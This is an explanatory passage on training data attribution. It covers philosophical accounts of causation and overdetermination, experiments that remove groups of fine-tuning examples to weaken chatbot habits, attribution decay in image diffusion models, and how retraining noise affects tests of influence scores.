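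Under Woodward's account, what a response failed to say can be a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gardener whose failure to water a plant causes its death, because watering would have saved it. By the same reasoning, a confident answer can cause overconfidence because an honest one would have prevented it. But rewriting random examples also raised abstention in most of the models, and a correct recipe isn't to blame for not saying "I don't know." The music example is different because its response should have said "I don't know." The engineer makes that judgment, since an influence score doesn't measure what a response should have said.

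### When no single text is necessary

Deleting a text can also fail to reveal its influence because other texts have the same effect. Suppose two posts call Sydney the capital of Australia. The chatbot gives the wrong answer 94% of the time if it trains on both posts, 90% if it trains on only one, and 5% if it trains on neither. Deleting one post lowers the rate by only 4 points. Adding the effects of the two separate deletions predicts a drop of 8 points for deleting both, but the actual drop is 89 points.

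Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes and each would have been enough. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's 2005 definition of an actual cause handles such cases by varying the circumstances. To keep things simple, suppose the chatbot says "Sydney" whenever its training data include at least one of the posts. The first post is an actual cause of that answer because:

1. The post is in the data, and the chatbot does say "Sydney".
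2. There are other circumstances, in which the second post is missing, where deleting the first post would change the answer.
3. If the first post stays in the data, the chatbot says "Sydney" whether or not the second post is there.

The same argument works for the second post, so each post is a cause even though neither was necessary. A further condition keeps irrelevant parts out of a cause. Halpern revised the definition in 2015 so that the test may hold other variables only at their actual values. Under the revised definition, the two posts together are a cause, and each alone is only part of it. Scoring single texts is closer to the earlier definition, and scoring groups is closer to the revised one.

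A cause in this sense may matter very little. Suppose 1,000 posts make the false claim and ten would be enough. Removing one post then makes a difference only after 990 others have been removed. In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed defining the degree of responsibility as 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed. Each post's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/991.

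Retraining on random halves of the data, a common way to test attribution methods, also varies which other posts are present. With two posts, the second is missing from about half of the runs, and in those runs the first post matters. With 1,000 posts, nearly every random half contains about 500 of them, so no single post makes a difference and the test detects no effect.

Adding texts is another option. Roughly, Andreas and Guenther (2022) analyze causation by removing the information about whether the effect occurs and asking whether the cause would then bring it about. They don't ask what would happen if the cause were absent. The matching experiment would add one post to training data that contain none of the other posts. It could show that the post was enough to produce the answer, which deletion can't show.

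### Removing groups of texts

If many texts jointly support a behavior, removing them all should weaken it. Rosser and Lee tested this on a fine-tuning set of 25,000 examples for OLMo 3 7B. They used several attribution methods to rank the examples for each of seven behaviors, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. Except for refusing harmful requests, this rarely weakened a behavior more than removing random examples did. Removing 10% of the data did not reduce how often the model told users that their feelings are valid, even though only about 0.2% of the examples combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings".

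Rewriting also failed in the one case tried. After the bold type was removed from the training data, the model still used bold in as many of its answers as before. Rewriting worked for abstention, but that doesn't show it works for every habit.

These failures may have occurred because the cause is spread so thinly through the data that removing even a quarter of it isn't enough, or because the cause lies outside the data, in an earlier stage of training. Rosser and Lee favor the second explanation for most of the habits. When they fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, every habit except refusal still became more common, though some less than others. Removing examples worked somewhat better in an earlier version of the model, which had seen less chatbot-like text.

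Refusal behaved like something the model learned from particular examples. Training on coding problems alone didn't produce it, but adding back the 25% of examples that ranked highest for refusal did. Removal also worked in a simpler test, where half of 12,000 examples gave risky financial advice. The model trained on all of them gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a language model judged worst lowered this to 0%, while removing the 6,000 that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered it only to 12.2%, not much better than the 13.9% for random removal. So when removing highly ranked examples doesn't weaken a habit, the reason may be that the ranking picked the wrong examples.

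### Attribution decay in image generators

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, provide direct evidence of how often no single part of an image generator's training data is necessary for a given picture. They asked how much a generated picture could change if they left any one image, or all the images of one person or by one artist, out of the training data.

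Testing each omission by retraining would require a new model every time. Instead, Dai and Gifford built each generator from several diffusion models, each trained on a different part of the data, and averaged their predictions. To remove an image, they switch off every component trained on it. They assign each image to a different combination of components, so every other image still has at least one active component that was trained on it. With 20 components and each image assigned to ten, there are 184,756 possible combinations, more than enough for their largest dataset.

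They then generate the picture again with the same random noise and, where there is one, the same prompt. If y is the original picture and yᵢ is the version without item i, the counterfactual radius is

$$R(y)=\max_i\; d(y,y_i)$$

where d is a measure of the difference between two pictures. A small radius means that no single omission changes the picture much.

Dai and Gifford trained 24 such generators on 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections, including faces, artworks and handwritten digits. The average radius shrank as the dataset grew, which they call attribution decay. This decay appeared whether an item was one image, one person or one artist, and whether they compared pixels or used a network that compares what pictures show. The radius correlated less closely with dataset size when they used the network (R² of 0.59) than when they compared pixels (0.85).

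Choosing the most similar training image as the source of a generated picture became less reliable as the datasets grew. For one picture generated by a model trained on 1,336 artworks, the closest training image was a 15th-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and removing all of Campin's work from the training data changed the picture considerably. For another picture, generated by a model trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the picture almost the same.

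The radius still shrank as the dataset grew when Dai and Gifford kept the share of data removed fixed. They divided the dataset into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, because a single image is a smaller share of a larger dataset.

Switching off components doesn't meet Woodward's fourth condition for an intervention, because it also weakens the influence of every other image those components saw. This probably exaggerates the changes, which makes a small radius more convincing. It could also exaggerate the decline in radius as the training set grows, if components trained on little data disagree more with one another. Dai and Gifford therefore trained 1,282 ordinary models from scratch, omitting one handwritten digit at a time from sets of 256 and 1,024. The radius was again smaller for the larger set.

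In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai argues that if removing each piece of data in turn leaves the output unchanged, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them. That conclusion follows if a cause has to be necessary. Under Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition, each of many interchangeable paintings could still be a cause, with a small degree of responsibility. Dai and Gifford suspect that the decay comes from redundancy, and they accept that attribution to larger groups may still work. Most tests of image attribution remove groups. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, for example, removes 500 images at once, 0.4% of the dataset.

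Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources* points out that deleting one file doesn't remove a painting from the training data if other reproductions of it remain.

### Is the exact picture the right target?

The target in this study is one exact picture, made from one particular sample of noise. If removing an artist's work leaves every pixel unchanged, everything about the picture is unchanged, including its style and subject. This happened in a simplified test with black-and-white digits, where 14 of 3,731 generated pictures had a radius of exactly zero.

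A small radius leaves more room for doubt. A copied signature takes up few pixels, so the measured distance between a picture with it and the same picture without it would be small, but the artist might care about the signature more than anything else in the image. Using several measures of difference makes it less likely that such a change is missed, but doesn't rule it out.

Some targets also depend on more than one picture. Removing all of Jones's landscapes might leave a particular landscape unchanged and still make the model worse at painting in Jones's style on request. Explaining that ability would require measuring it over many pictures and prompts that name the artist. The text-prompted models in the study generated only faces, so the results don't show whether this would happen.

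Explaining an image's probability instead of the exact image may not help, though. Mlodozeniec, Eschenhagen and colleagues found that when their diffusion models had enough training data, removing half of it hardly changed the log-probability of a generated image.

Whether attribution decays in the same way in language models is an open question. Suppose the target were the exact reply, with the same random draws each time. Many omissions from the training data would then leave "Sydney" in place, and the radius would be zero, even if those omissions made "Sydney" less probable.

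### When retraining gives a different answer each time

Two training runs on the same data usually produce different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. The target's value therefore varies across runs, and deleting a text changes the distribution of those values. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting the whole distribution.

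The analyst then has to choose which feature of the distribution matters. Suppose that with a certain post in the data, every run produces a chatbot that says "Sydney" 50% of the time. Without the post, half of the runs produce a chatbot that says it 5% of the time, and the other half 95%. The average is 50% either way, so the post has no influence on the average but a large effect on the spread. A developer who will train only once and release the result may care more about the spread.

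Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small regression problem. Removing one training point changed the average prediction most, while removing a different point most changed the distribution of predictions as a whole. The second removal shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions much less certain. With handwritten digits, they also found training examples that affected the variance a good deal but the mean very little.

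Influence functions can estimate these effects without retraining on the reduced data. The analyst trains several models on the full data, computes the target fᵣ and the score of z in each run r, and predicts the value without z as

$$f_r-\tfrac{1}{N}\,\mathcal{I}_{f,r}(z)$$

Comparing the predicted values with the original ones gives an estimate of the change in the mean, the variance or any other feature.

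Noise also makes it hard to check a leave-one-out prediction. Suppose deleting a text changes the average target by δ, and separate runs vary with a standard deviation of σ. With n runs on each dataset, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For δ to be twice as large as that error, the number of runs must be

$$n=\frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

If δ is a tenth of σ, this means 800 runs with the text and 800 without it.

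Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out retraining is a noisy test of influence functions, not a fundamentally wrong one. Noise may therefore explain some of the low correlations that Bae and colleagues found when they deleted single examples. This doesn't show that the scores were right, because a noisy test is no better at confirming predictions than at refuting them.

### Matching the test to the target

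Retraining tests an attribution only if the test measures the quantity that the scores predict. In the experiment on abstention, the scores predicted changes in the log-probability of 300 short replies, but the test counted how often the models abstained in their own words. Doubling an example's weight could make those 300 replies more likely without making the model abstain on any more questions. The results of Luo and colleagues show that the scores are a poor guide to reweighting for someone who wants more abstention. Checking whether the scores predicted the log-probability changes correctly would require measuring the same 300 replies after retraining.

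A test can also match the target closely. In the grammar experiments, Dai and colleagues ranked sentences by their effect on the model's preference between the two members of each minimal pair, then measured that preference in new pairs of the same kind. Preference and accuracy are still different quantities, but a change in one is much more likely to come with a change in the other.

The same rule applies when two targets give different rankings. In the invented Sydney example, article B, which correctly names Canberra, scores 6 for "Sydney" and −4 for "Sydney" rather than "Canberra". The score of 6 predicts that deleting the article will make "Sydney" less likely. Suppose an engineer deletes it, retrains, and finds that the chatbot now favors "Sydney" over "Canberra" more strongly. Both scores may still be correct, because the log-probability of "Sydney" may have fallen while that of "Canberra"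 fell even more. In that case, the disagreement between the rankings would not be evidence against either. The score of 6 would be wrong only if the log-probability of "Sydney" itself had not fallen.
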